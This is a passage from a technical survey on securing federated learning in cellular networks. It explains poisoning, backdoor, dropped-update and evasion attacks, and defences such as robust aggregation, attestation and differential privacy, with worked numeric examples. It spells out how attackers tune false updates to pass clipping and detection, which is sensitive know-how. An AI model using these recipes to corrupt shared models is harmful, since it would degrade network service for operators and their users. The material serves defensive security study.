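The attacker plants a backdoor by training the captured station's model on examples that pair a trigger with a wrong answer. The backdoor stays dormant until the trigger appears in the input, so an accuracy test on ordinary data, which doesn't contain the trigger, can't find it. Researchers therefore also report the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen answer.

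Free riders take the shared model and contribute little or nothing to it. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes participants that train on a fraction of their data, return random numbers, or pass off a small dataset as a large one to collect a reward. A station with a failed processor could have the same effect without any ill intent. The shared model learns more slowly and never learns the situations that occur only at the idle station.

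Overall accuracy hides such gaps because it weights each situation by how often it occurs. If Saturday evenings at the stadium make up 0.5% of the test examples, a model that gets them all wrong loses at most half a percentage point of accuracy. An operator would have to score the model separately by station and by hour to see the failure.

### One station against nine

Suppose ten base stations have equal weight in the average, and nine of them propose to raise one parameter by 0.10. If the tenth sends −1.9, the average becomes (0.9 − 1.9)/10 = −0.10, so the shared parameter falls by 0.10 instead of rising by 0.10, as it would have if the tenth had agreed. An attacker who wants the average to be t sends 10t minus the sum of the honest proposals.

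The attacker usually doesn't know the sum of the honest changes in advance. P V and colleagues' account implies that this matters less late in training, when those changes nearly cancel out and sending ten times the desired change is enough. An attacker who applies the method to every parameter at once can replace the shared model with one of their choosing.

An update of −1.9 is easy to spot because it is nineteen times as large as the honest ones and has the opposite sign. A server that limits the size of updates or compares them with each other would stop it. Serious attackers therefore accept a smaller effect and send updates close to the honest ones. Suppose the nine honest updates average 0.10 and range from 0.02 to 0.18. A captured station that sends 0.02 looks like an honest one, but it lowers the average only to 0.092.

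These small shifts add up over many rounds, and each shift grows with the number of captured stations. Suppose the server averages updates from ten stations and rejects any beyond ±0.30. One station sending −0.30 cuts the average from 0.10 to 0.06. Three stations doing so bring it to (0.7 − 0.9)/10 = −0.02, which reverses the direction of training even though every update is within the limit. The more the honest stations' updates differ from one another, the further a false update can deviate without standing out.

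A free rider that returns the model unchanged sends a change of zero, which lowers the average from 0.1 to 0.09, so each round makes a tenth less progress. If the server weights stations by the number of examples they report, a free rider that claims half of the total cuts progress by half.

### False records in computer-network data

In *Federated Learning Under Attack*, Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues (2025) compared label flipping with feature poisoning on two public network traffic datasets, CIC and UNSW. They split each dataset among ten participants that trained a shared neural network to classify traffic as benign or malicious, and they poisoned only one participant's records. For feature poisoning, they used a random forest, another type of machine-learning model, to find the feature that most influenced the classification, then replaced its values. The table gives the shared model's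 accuracy at each share of poisoned records that they tested with both attacks on both datasets.

| Poisoned share of one participant's records | CIC, labels flipped | CIC, feature altered | UNSW, labels flipped | UNSW, feature altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8% | 96.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| 1% | 4.3% | 96.4% | 85.5% | 82.0% |
| 20% | 12.8% | 74.3% | 18.0% | 46.8% |
| 25% | 92.0% | 96.8% | 71.0% | 90.2% |

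Nowroozi and colleagues conclude that label flipping fails because the server can easily detect the loss of accuracy, while feature poisoning goes undetected and leaves accuracy high. This is plausible, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. Accuracy improved in all four columns when the poisoned share rose from 20% to 25%. On CIC, flipping 1% of one participant's labels, about 0.1% of the training data, apparently destroyed the detector, yet flipping 3% left its accuracy at 96.8%. The researchers used a random learning rate and don't report how much results varied over repeated runs, so chance may explain much of the pattern.

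Their attack success rate is also hard to interpret. For label flipping, they define it as the model's accuracy on test data with every label reversed, so it is roughly 100% minus the ordinary accuracy and adds no information. For feature poisoning, they altered the feature in the test data. If they again recorded accuracy, a high figure would mean that the attack failed, because the detector still classified the altered traffic correctly. The experiment stopped at classifying stored records, so it doesn't show whether the attacks would affect a network's service.

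### A poisoned traffic forecast

Forecasting is closer to network management, because a controller can use the forecast to decide how much capacity to provide. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based Wireless Traffic Prediction*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) used records of internet traffic in Milan, divided into square cells about 235 metres wide. They had 100 randomly chosen base stations train a shared model to predict the next interval's load. The attacker adds fake stations instead of capturing real ones. Each round, the fake stations receive the shared model and return false parameters, without seeing the real stations' data or knowing the aggregation rule.

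Each fake station pushes the shared model back towards a base model, such as the one training started from. Suppose a parameter started at 0.20 and honest training has raised it to 0.44. At the default strength of 10, the fake station subtracts ten times that increase and returns 0.44 − 10 × 0.24 = −1.96.

Without an attack, the forecast had a mean absolute error of 0.211. When fake stations made up 20% of the group, the error under plain averaging passed 100, where the researchers capped their scale. Taking the median of each parameter instead, which ignores a few extreme values, kept the error to 0.229 with 5% fake stations and 0.258 with 10%, but at 20% it passed 100 again. Under five older attacks, also with 20% fake stations, the error with the median stayed below 0.27.

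Zhang and colleagues present the fake updates as indistinguishable from honest ones, which is hard to accept at this strength. Even if the server missed them, engineers would notice that the forecast's error was hundreds of times its usual level as soon as the real traffic arrived. The result at strength 1 is more worrying because the error was 0.501, a little over twice the normal level, which an operator could mistake for a mediocre model or an unusual month.

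The paper argues that false forecasts can cause congestion and poor service, but the experiment measured only forecast error and did not connect the forecasts to a controller. The reported error also does not show whether forecasts were too high or too low, although a sleep controller does more harm when they are too low.

### Backdoors in intrusion detection

An intrusion detector watches traffic for signs of attack, and several organisations may train one together because each sees only some kinds of attack. A backdoor in the shared detector would let the attacker's traffic pass. Merzouk (2024), in *A Landscape of Adversarial Threats to Machine Learning-Based Intrusion Detection*, tested such a backdoor on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset with nine families of attack. In the basic experiment, ten participants, each with 82 traffic records, trained a shared detector for 100 rounds. The one malicious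 participant set a chosen field in its records to the highest value found in the training data and labelled those records benign. Merzouk ran each setting 100 times.

Average accuracy on clean traffic fell from 83.2% to 81.0%. Accuracy across clean runs had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so an operator who trained the model once could not have detected the drop. The attack success rate ranged from 17% to 99.99%, depending on which field served as the trigger, with a median of 67%.

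The highest figure overstates the effect of the poisoning, because its trigger, a particular connection-state value, got attacks past the detector more than 64% of the time even without poisoning. Merzouk also warns that changing the connection state or the protocol can make the traffic inconsistent or stop the attack from working. An attacker would need a trigger that keeps the attack working, which rules out some of the most effective fields.

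When the trigger was a numeric field, the attack's success rate depended on the share of malicious participants and hardly at all on the size of the group. In groups of 20 to 500, the success rate was 63% to 65% with a malicious share of 10%, at least 96% with 20%, and more than 99% with 30%. The loss of accuracy also grew with the malicious share, reaching 3.8 to 6.2 points at 40%, so a patient attacker might prefer to control fewer participants. In several settings the success rate dropped during the first 20 rounds and climbed later, so a test early in training could miss the backdoor.

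Tusar and Sazid (2026) also found, in *When Does Trust Help?*, that one malicious participant in ten can be enough to corrupt a shared model. They trained detectors with ten participants on three traffic datasets, repeating each setting six times. The malicious participants planted a backdoor and reversed the sign of their updates. On one dataset, under plain averaging, the backdoor succeeded 84% of the time with one malicious participant and 94% with two. Strong triggers, which shift the chosen features far from their usual values, defeated every defence tested on two of the three datasets. Making the trigger stronger barely affected the detector's performance on clean traffic.

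Tusar and Sazid also saw an apparently large advantage for one defence in a pilot with three repetitions, but it did not hold with six. Single results in this field, including Nowroozi and colleagues', therefore deserve little weight. Both backdoor studies counted stored records that a detector wrongly marked as benign, but neither measured an effect on service. What an intruder could do after passing the detector depends on the network's other defences.

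Evicting the attacker may not remove the backdoor. Lian, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, reviewed 19 studies of backdoors planted by several participants, and one of those attacks still succeeded 99.5%, 79.5% and 57.8% of the time on three image datasets after 120 rounds of purely honest training. Twelve of the 19 studies did not report what happened after the attackers stopped. An operator who recovers a stolen cabinet after a week should therefore not assume that further training will clean the model. (Backdoors in reinforcement-learning policies, where the trigger changes an action, come later.)

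### Dropping honest updates

An attacker can damage the shared model by blocking genuine updates. Suppose nine village stations propose +0.10 for a parameter and the station beside the stadium proposes −0.20, because its Saturday evenings are different. The average is 0.07. If the attacker blocks the stadium's update, the average rises to 0.10. The server still receives only genuine updates, but the model no longer learns about the stadium.

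*Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who can drop traffic between participants and the server, for instance by compromising a router or jamming a radio link. Encryption hides the contents of the updates, but the attacker can still see who sends them. The attacker also joins the training as an ordinary participant and so receives the shared model after each round. It tests the model on its own examples of the situation in which it wants the model to perform badly, and records which rounds improved the results. Participants who repeatedly appear in those rounds probably hold the relevant data, so the attacker starts dropping their traffic.

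One test divided short texts in 14 categories among 60 participants. Fifteen of them held texts in the category under attack. The server chose ten participants per round, and after watching for 30 rounds, the attacker had correctly identified ten of the 15 on average. When the attacker dropped five of the participants it had picked out from then on, final accuracy on that category fell from 53% to 6%, whereas dropping five at random left it at 54%. Averaged over all the tests with encrypted traffic, overall accuracy fell by only about 1%.

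The attack was much weaker on handwritten digits, where dropping five of 15 participants lowered accuracy on the chosen digit from 80% to 78%. Severi and colleagues did not test any network-management task. Their method of finding targets also depends on the server choosing a different group each round. If all ten stations train in every round, an attacker who sees only encrypted traffic cannot compare them. However, the attacker may do just as well by using a map to find the station beside the stadium.

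A server can detect that an update is missing but may not be able to determine why, because radio links and routers also fail without an attack. Severi and colleagues propose that the server run the same calculation as the attacker and select the most useful participants more often. That can help when a large pool holds several stations with similar data, but not when the missing station is the only one with data from a stadium crowd. An operator should therefore investigate when the same station repeatedly drops out of training.

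### Attackers that work alone

Until recently, most attacks designed to get past a server's defences assumed that the captured devices worked together. The devices pooled their honest models to estimate how much honest updates vary, then all sent the same, or nearly the same, false update just inside that range. To coordinate, they needed a channel between them, which a firewall might detect, and a shared command server, whose loss could end the attack. These requirements were one reason to consider such attacks impractical.

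*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) shows that attackers can corrupt a shared model without communicating with each other or knowing the server's aggregation rule. Each captured participant first computes an honest update from its own data. It then estimates how far it can safely deviate from that update by measuring how much the shared model changed between past rounds, which the server reveals to every participant. Late in training, those changes are about as large as the differences between honest participants' updates. The attacker adds a change of roughly that size to its honest update, in a harmful direction.

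With 20% of participants malicious, the XFED attack cut accuracy on a benchmark of handwritten digits from 95% to about 14% under plain averaging. Taking the median instead limited the loss to 12 points, but accuracy fell by 79 points under FLAME, a more elaborate defence. In most tests, XFED did more harm than earlier attacks whose participants shared information. The tests covered images, shopping records and human movement, but no network-control task.

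Coordination also matters less for backdoors than researchers had thought. Many researchers have argued that attackers do better when each trains on a different piece of the trigger. Lian and colleagues point out that the usual comparison, between several attackers with pieces and one attacker with the whole trigger, changes both the number of attackers and whether the trigger is split. They tested these separately in 875 training runs on images. Adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally. In one comparison, a single attacker who injected poisoned updates four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers.

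XFED's attackers still have a common purpose and run the same malicious code, and they still need a large share of the participants. In a group of ten stations, 20% is two stations. Mouri and colleagues envision malware that spreads through a software flaw or a compromised update and then acts on each device separately. Such malware could exploit flaws common to the base stations, and the operator would find no suspicious messages between them.

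FLTrust held up best of the defences against XFED, losing 7 points on the digits. It compares each participant's update with one the server computes from a small trusted dataset of its own. Mouri and colleagues object that federated learning is supposed to keep client data off the server. The objection is strong when the participants are competing companies, but weaker when one operator owns all the stations and can vouch for some of their records.

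## Choosing who may take part and how to combine their updates

An operator can protect a shared model by deciding which stations may send updates before training begins. In every training round, it also decides how far each update may move the model. Both decisions are hard in a small group, where an honest station in an unusual place can look more suspicious than a careful attacker.

### Admitting stations

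To authenticate its updates, each station signs them with a private key, ideally stored in a chip that never releases it, and the server accepts only updates signed by stations on its list. This prevents Sybil attacks, in which an attacker invents participants, and would have kept out the fake stations that ruined the Milan traffic forecast. A captured station can still sign false updates with its genuine key. A registered station could also overstate its example count to gain influence, so the server has to weight all stations equally or take the counts from the operator's traffic records.

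Hardware attestation checks what a station's software did. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built one such system, Sentinel, described in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*. The server sends each participant the current model and a fresh random number. While the participant trains, a recorder logs the order in which the program's steps run and how the training data, learning rate and parameters change. The recorder sits in a part of the processor that ordinary software cannot alter, and it signs the log together with the update and the random number so that a participant cannot reuse an old report. The server checks that the steps ran in the expected order and that nothing changed the data after loading, and it excludes any update that fails.

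On Raspberry Pi computers, the recording added 9% to 20% to training time, and the server needed less than 7 milliseconds to check a report. No backdoor succeeded against Sentinel in any test, but every attack tested tampered with the training program or its variables, which the recorder monitors. Zhang, Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not directly defend against physical attacks, including attacks on sensors. If a thief alters a station's load counters before the program reads them, the program trains correctly on false data and the report is genuine. Attestation still helps, because the attacker must find false records that produce the desired update instead of sending arbitrary numbers.

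Reputation systems rate participants by their past behaviour. In *Toward Securing Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks in Zero Touch B5G networks* (Ben Saad, Brik and Ksentini), ten network slices train a model to predict how quickly a 5G core function registers new phones. A reinforcement-learning agent picks the slice with the best reputation to vet the others. That slice receives all the updates, reduces each to two numbers, groups them into clusters and accepts those in its own cluster. The data came from a 5G testbed with emulated phones. In the published plots, the updates from one to three malicious slices are generally separate from the others.

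This gives one participant a lot of power. Under the scheme's reward formula, a slice gains reputation if it reports at least one malicious participant, even if the shared model gets worse after the removal. A dishonest slice could therefore earn trust by accusing an honest one. It could also behave well until the agent picks it and then decide whose updates count. The vetting slice also sees everyone else's updates, which is a concern when rival companies own the slices.

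Another approach is to keep changing the set of participants, so that a captured device does not take part in every round. *Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* (Kianpisheh, Taleb and colleagues, 2025) simulated ten mobile devices that jointly learned to detect denial-of-service traffic. Accuracy reached 92% in the fifth round without an attack, but fell to 5% when two to four captured devices sent crude false updates. Leaving out two devices at random each round raised accuracy to 57% at best, and leaving out four was worse because it removed more honest models. The gain was modest because, with two attackers among ten devices, a random choice of two removes both attackers only once in 45 rounds on average.

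One defence uses the network traffic each device receives to predict which devices an attacker is taking over, and excludes them. It reached up to 88% accuracy, but the predictor missed 27% of attacks and wrongly flagged 24% of harmless traffic. Because of these false alarms, the defended model reached only 86% under a subtler attack, while the undefended model stayed close to its normal accuracy. The method also assumes that a takeover shows up in a device's traffic, so it would miss a thief who opens the cabinet and plugs in a laptop. Rotation also lets an attacker who drops honest updates compare rounds to find targets.

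### Rules for combining the updates

Some captured stations will pass every admission check, so the server also needs an aggregation rule that limits their effect. Suppose m stations send it updates g₁ to gₘ. Each update is a list with one change per parameter. The length of an update, written ‖g‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Norm clipping sets a maximum length C for updates. The server replaces each update g with g · min(1, C/‖g‖), which shortens long updates without changing their direction, and then averages the m results. Together, f attackers can contribute at most f · C/m to the length of the average. Clipping doesn't identify attackers, and it doesn't change a false update that is no longer than C.

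Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules for combining updates that treat each parameter separately. A "Byzantine" participant is one that may send anything. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter, or the average of the two middle values if the number of values is even. The trimmed mean removes a share β of the values from each end, the largest and the smallest, and averages the rest. The operator must choose a β that is at least the share of attackers and less than one half.

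Krum compares whole updates. As Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, defined it, the operator assumes a number f of attackers, and the server gives each update a score:

s(i) = Σ ‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖², summed over the m − f − 2 updates gⱼ nearest to gᵢ

The server then uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the others. The score counts only near neighbours, which removes the influence of extreme updates. If it summed the distances to all the other updates, two attackers could defeat it. One would send an extreme update that drags the centre of the whole set away from the honest stations, and the other would send an update at the new centre, where the sum is smallest.

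For FLTrust's comparison with trusted data, the server in *FLTrust* (2020) trains on a clean dataset, by default 100 examples, in every round to get its own update g₀. It gives each participant a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between gᵢ and g₀, or zero if the cosine is negative. It then rescales every update to the length of g₀ and takes the average weighted by trust:

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

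g = Σ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σ TSᵢ

An update that points away from the server's own gets no weight, and a huge update counts no more than a small one.

### The stadium station and the attacker

Suppose six stations each send an update to one parameter. The four village stations send 0.08, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.12, and the station beside the stadium sends −0.30. These five updates are honest, and their average is 0.022. An attacker controls the sixth station, which sends 0.02.

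| Rule | Result | Stadium's −0.30 | Attacker's 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.022 | Counts in full | Counts in full |
| Norm clipping, limit 0.12 | 0.052 | Shrinks to −0.12 | Counts in full |
| Median | 0.09 | Counts only as a low value | Counts only as a low value |
| Trimmed mean, one value dropped at each end | 0.078 | Dropped | Averaged with three village values |
| Krum, one assumed attacker | 0.10 | Ignored | Ignored, like all but one village |
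| FLTrust, server's own update 0.10 | 0.10 | No trust | Full trust, enlarged to 0.10 |

The plain mean comes closest to the honest average, partly because the attacker happened to send a value near it. The median, trimmed mean, Krum and FLTrust all produce a model suited to villages, and none of them singles out the attacker. Krum gives a score of 0.0009 to the village it selects, 0.018 to the attacker and 0.41 to the stadium, so the stadium, which is honest but unusual, looks more than 20 times as suspicious as the attacker.

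Trimming even helps the attacker a little. If the sixth station had honestly sent 0.10, the plain mean would have been 0.035 and the trimmed mean 0.098. By sending 0.02 instead, the attacker lowers the plain mean by 0.013 and the trimmed mean by 0.02. Trimming discards only one low value, the stadium's, so the attacker's value stays in and is averaged over four stations instead of six.

With a single parameter, an update's direction is only a plus or minus sign, so this example makes FLTrust look cruder than it is. The result still depends on where the server collected its clean data. If the data had come from the stadium, the server's own update would be near −0.30 and FLTrust would treat the four villages' updates as untrustworthy.

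No formula can solve this from the six numbers alone, because the server would have received the same list if a thief had captured the stadium station and sent a false −0.30 while the sixth station sent a genuine 0.02. The server needs information from outside the updates, such as an attestation report, trusted records from the stadium or a visit to the cabinet.

### How many attackers each rule tolerates

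The assumptions behind published limits on the number of attackers matter more than the limits themselves. Yin and colleagues prove that the median and the trimmed mean can withstand attackers who make up less than half of the group, provided that every station draws its data from the same distribution. They also prove that no rule can fully remove the attackers' influence. With n examples at each of m stations and a share α of attackers, the error is at least on the order of α/√n + 1/√(nm). More data at each station helps because honest stations' updates then agree more closely, which makes an attacker's update easier to distinguish. That reasoning fails for the stadium, because its data follow a different distribution from a village's and their updates would differ however much data they collected.

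The proof for the median also requires, in practice, more than four participants for every model parameter, because it includes a term that grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of participants. Six stations are therefore too few even for a model with two parameters. The median may still work for them, but the proof doesn't cover their case. The proof for the trimmed mean drops this condition and instead requires extreme updates to be rarer.

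Large models are harder to protect because an attacker can shift every parameter slightly. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) compares the rules under a weaker assumption, that the spread of honest updates is limited in every direction. Under this assumption, the worst-case error of the median and trimmed mean is √d times that of the best estimators, where d is the number of parameters. The factor is 100 for a modest network with 10,000 parameters.

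To tolerate f attackers among m participants, Krum requires 2f + 2 < m, so it needs at least five participants to tolerate one attacker, and ten can tolerate three. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that honest updates are random draws from one distribution and do not vary much. With six participants and one attacker, the typical distance of an honest update from the true average must be less than about a quarter of that average's size. The four villages easily meet this condition. With the stadium included, the typical distance is 0.16 and the average's size is 0.022, a ratio of about seven, so the guarantee does not apply.

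FLTrust's guarantee holds for any number of attackers, provided that the participants' data and the server's clean examples all come from the same distribution and that the training problem has a single best solution. The second condition does not generally hold for neural networks. The guarantee also weakens as the model grows relative to the clean dataset.

### What an update reveals

Every rule except the plain mean requires the server to inspect or alter individual updates before averaging, and an update can reveal the data used to compute it. Suppose a forecaster multiplies the number of phones, x, by a weight and adds a constant. One training step on one record changes the constant by an amount proportional to the forecast's error, and changes the weight by that same amount times x. If the constant changes by 0.02 and the weight by 0.06, anyone who sees the update can divide 0.06 by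 0.02 and learn that the station was serving three phones. The same division works on the first layer of many neural networks.

Training on many records blends them and makes them harder to recover. An attacker can still guess a set of records, compute the update they would produce and adjust the guess until that update matches the real one. P V and colleagues call this a reconstruction attack and distinguish it from inference attacks, which reveal only whether a particular record was in the training data or what general properties the data had. Inference attacks may be enough to do harm. A value of −0.30 among values near 0.10 shows that something unusual happens at that station, and if the station belongs to an army, its location and the timing of the change could be what an enemy wants to know.

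### Encrypting the updates

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the total without seeing the individual updates. In the usual design, each pair of stations agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two stations with updates of 0.08 and 0.10 share the number 5, they send 5.08 and −4.90. Neither value alone reveals the station's update, but the sum is still 0.18. If a station drops out partway through, as can happen on an unreliable link, its random numbers no longer cancel, so the protocol needs a way for the other stations to reconstruct them.

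When encryption hides each station's update from the server, the server can calculate only a sum or an average. It cannot take a median, measure Krum's distances or compare each update's direction with that of its own, so it includes an attacker's −1.9 just as it would an honest 0.10. The encryption therefore protects attackers from inspection as well as honest stations, and it leaves the operator with averaging, the one rule that a single participant can control completely.

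There are several proposed ways out, and each gives something up.

- The server can combine stations in small groups, see only each group's total, and take the median of the group averages. Pairing the six stations in the order listed above gives averages of 0.09, 0.115 and −0.14, and a median of 0.09. One attacker spoils a whole group, however. Yin and colleagues note that an earlier method of this kind fails once every group contains one attacker, and in three pairs, two captured stations in different pairs already hold the majority.
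- Each station can attach a cryptographic proof that its hidden update is no longer than the limit. This restores clipping but not comparison between stations, and the proofs take computing time that a base station may not have.
- Stations can split their updates into secret shares from which the server learns only the distances between updates. Krum needs nothing more. The distances still show that the stadium is unusual, and the number of messages rises steeply with the size of the group.
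- The server can decrypt and compare the updates inside protected hardware. Zhang, Jin and colleagues describe an earlier system, SEAR, in which participants check the server's protected area before sending anything. Any rule can then run at close to normal speed, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the code inside.

A single operator that owns all the stations may not need any of these. It is already entitled to see their traffic records, so it can encrypt updates on the way to the server, inspect them there and focus on protecting the server. The conflict arises when several operators train together, or when slices belong to rival customers.

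### Adding noise

Differential privacy takes a different approach and limits what anyone can learn about a single record. Each station shortens its update to a fixed length and adds random noise before sending it. For the common Gaussian version, Hossain, Badsha and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Gaussian Noise Variance for Dynamic Differential Poisoning in Federated Learning*, give the minimum standard deviation of the noise:

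σ ≥ c · S/ε, where c² > 2 ln(1.25/δ)

The sensitivity S is the most that one record can change the update. A smaller privacy budget ε means stricter protection, and δ is a small probability of exceeding that budget.

The added noise affects small groups most. Suppose one record can change a station's update by 0.01, with ε = 0.7 and δ = 0.001, values that Hossain and colleagues also used. Then c is about 3.8, and each station adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.054. Averaging over six stations reduces this to 0.022, which is as large as the average of the honest updates. Averaging over 600 stations would reduce it to 0.0022.

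Noise added for privacy can also hide malicious updates. Hossain and colleagues trained a model on household electricity measurements and found that stricter privacy raised its error even without an attacker. They then had malicious participants disguise false updates as privacy noise and adjust the strength based on earlier rounds. A detector that compares each update with the average of the others was right 92.2% of the time when 30% of participants sent random values, but only 85.4% against the disguised updates. With 10% malicious participants, the accuracy of a detector that also checked each update's effect on the model's error fell from 94.6% to 80.8%. As a defense, the researchers had a reinforcement-learning agent choose the amount of noise. Their results address whether the agent's learning converged, but don't show that the defense stops the attack.

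### Tests against attackers who know the rule

A defence has to work even when the attacker knows how it operates. *FLTrust* tested several aggregation rules against an attacker who knew the rule and every honest update. The experiments used handwritten digits divided unevenly among 100 participants, 20 of them attackers. An attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error from 10% to 91%. An attack designed for the trimmed mean and the median raised their errors from 6% to 23% and 43%. Plain averaging had an error of 28% under the same attack, so the median did worse than no defence. FLTrust's error stayed at 6% even under an attack designed for it. A model trained only on FLTrust's 100 clean examples had an error of 21%, so the clean data alone cannot explain that result.

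Robust rules can also increase error when nobody attacks. On small colour photographs with no attacker, Krum's error was 54%, compared with 16% for plain averaging and 18% for FLTrust.

Results for backdoors are similar. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested Sentinel, they also ran the older rules on unevenly divided pictures of clothing, against a backdoor designed for Krum. The backdoor succeeded 18% of the time under plain averaging, 59% under the median, 50% under FLTrust and 99.5% under Krum. The individual figures call for some caution, because another table in the paper lists 88.5% accuracy for Krum on photographs where no other method reached 70%, which looks like a mistake. The pattern is still plausible, since averaging dilutes a subtle false update, while Krum may select it and use nothing else.

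*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these defences, requires at least two participants that the server knows are honest. The server reduces each update to two numbers, along the two directions in which the updates differ most, and groups updates that lie close together. It uses the distances between the known honest updates to decide what counts as close. It then keeps the group that contains the known honest updates, or the group nearest to them. A small neural network places artificial points around the edge of that group, so that honest updates lying slightly outside can join it in a second round of grouping. The server averages the real updates that remain.

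The table shows accuracy on small colour photographs with 20 participants, under an attack that shifts each false update only slightly against the honest average. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Rule | No attack | Up to 10% malicious | Up to 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 82.0% | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 17.2% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 16.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% | 16.7% |
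| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 20.2% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.7% |

Two attackers among 20 cut FLTrust's accuracy by 24 points, although it had held up well in the paper that introduced it and against XFED. The same kind of subtle attack barely harmed Kianpisheh and colleagues' undefended traffic detector, even with a larger share of attackers. Results evidently do not carry over from one task to another, so an operator has to test an aggregation rule on its own forecasting or control problem.

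Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how EnCAgg works. The attacker keeps its false updates close to the honest ones in the two directions the server examines and deviates in all the others. EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5% with 10% malicious participants and 94.7% with 60%, while the other rules scored between 70% and 76%. EnCAgg's accuracy is encouraging, but the comparison means less because the other rules were tested against an attack designed to defeat EnCAgg, and the paper does not name the dataset. It also does not describe dividing the data unevenly, the condition that causes trouble for base stations. In these tests, a group formed only around an update with at least five close neighbours, so six stations could easily produce no group.

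### Small groups with uneven data

With only a handful of base stations, the operator should first identify which ones have traffic similar enough for their updates to be compared, and then choose a rule for combining the updates. For four village stations with similar traffic, a median or trimmed mean will limit the influence of one captured station. The stadium station has no peer in the group, so it could train with stadium stations in other cities, or share most of the model with the villages and keep its own final layers. The operator should form these groups from maps and traffic plans rather than from the updates, because an attacker can shape a captured station's updates to place it in any group.

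If all six sites must share one model, clipping with equal weights is a sensible start. In the example, it preserved more of the stadium's influence than any other protective rule did. The operator should base the clipping limit on rounds it has reason to believe were clean. Separate limits for different kinds of site would avoid shrinking the stadium's update every time. Attestation adds 9% to 20% to training time, but it is worth using where the hardware supports it because even one arbitrary update does great damage in a small group.

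Trusted records are more useful here than a more elaborate formula, provided they cover unusual sites. A hundred clean examples from villages alone would lead the server to reject the stadium's update. The operator can keep verified records from a few evenings at every kind of site and compare the new model's errors on them with and without a suspicious update. If leaving out the −0.30 update makes the stadium forecast worse and the village forecasts no better, the update is probably honest.

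An engineer should then investigate whatever remains unexplained. Training can wait, unlike live control, so the stations can run last week's model while the engineer visits the cabinet and compares its counters with the core network's records. Excluding a station automatically avoids that visit, but may remove the only training data from a stadium crowd.

Joint training may also not be worth the risk for so few sites. The six stations can each train on their own records or start from a model the operator trained centrally. They would learn more slowly about rare nights, but a thief with one cabinet key would corrupt one station's model instead of all six.

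## Protecting the measurements a trained controller acts on

A sleep controller acts on telemetry, so anyone who falsifies the telemetry can make it switch off a station full of callers, even if the operator trained it on clean records with no captured station in the group. This attack is called evasion, which means altering a trained model's inputs so that it makes a wrong decision. The attacker does not need to touch the controller's training or parameters. The policy may be sound, in that it picks the right action for the measurements it receives.

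### The network and the controller's view of it

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set out the problem formally. The network is in a true state s. The attacker replaces it with a false view ν(s), and the policy π chooses its action a from that view. The action then changes the real network:

a ~ π( · | ν(s)), with ν(s) ∈ B(s)

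s′ ~ p( · | s, a)

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from", and p gives the probabilities of the next state s′, which depend on the true state, not the false view. Suppose 30 phones are using the small station on the edge of town and the attacker changes the count it reports to three. The policy then puts the station to sleep, which would be right for three phones, and disconnects all 30 from it.

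B(s) is the set of false views the attacker can present when the true state is s. Without limits on B(s), the attacker could make every station look empty all the time. In practice, the attacker's position and the checks that a false report must pass limit B(s). If the operator rejects any count more than 10% away from the core network's own count of 30 phones, the attacker can report only 27 to 33. A defence can shrink B(s) with such checks, or it can make the policy's choice vary less across the views in B(s).

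### Why errors accumulate

A controller's mistake changes the network in which it makes its next decision, whereas a model that sorts stored records can mislabel one without affecting the next. Suppose the sleep controller decides once a minute, but a sleeping station stays off for at least 15 minutes to avoid switching on and off repeatedly. One false reading then removes the station's coverage for at least 15 minutes, and four an hour, timed to the end of each sleep period, keep it off all night. Meanwhile, its phones move to the neighbouring station, whose accurate measurements now show congestion. The neighbour's controller may pass some of them to a third cell or cut everyone's bitrate. Either decision suits the current state of the network, even though one false reading caused the congestion.

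Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the total loss. Let V(s) be the expected total reward from state s without an attacker, and Ṽ(s) the total under the worst false views that B(s) allows. Then, for every state:

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R · D

R is the largest possible reward or penalty for one step, and γ is the discount on later rewards. D is the most that a false view can shift the policy's action probabilities. For a sleep controller, this is the largest change in its probability of choosing sleep. The factor multiplying R · D is 2 if only the present step counts (γ = 0), 182 at γ = 0.9, and 19,802 at γ = 0.99.

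The bound is loose. At γ = 0.9, two totals can never differ by more than 20R, so the formula adds information only when D is below about 0.11. A controller that always takes the action with the highest Q value switches from staying awake to sleeping at some threshold, so D equals 1 if the true state and a false view can fall on opposite sides of it. The proof also covers only attackers whose false view depends on the current state alone, not those who wait for the right moment.

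### False reports from a station or a cell

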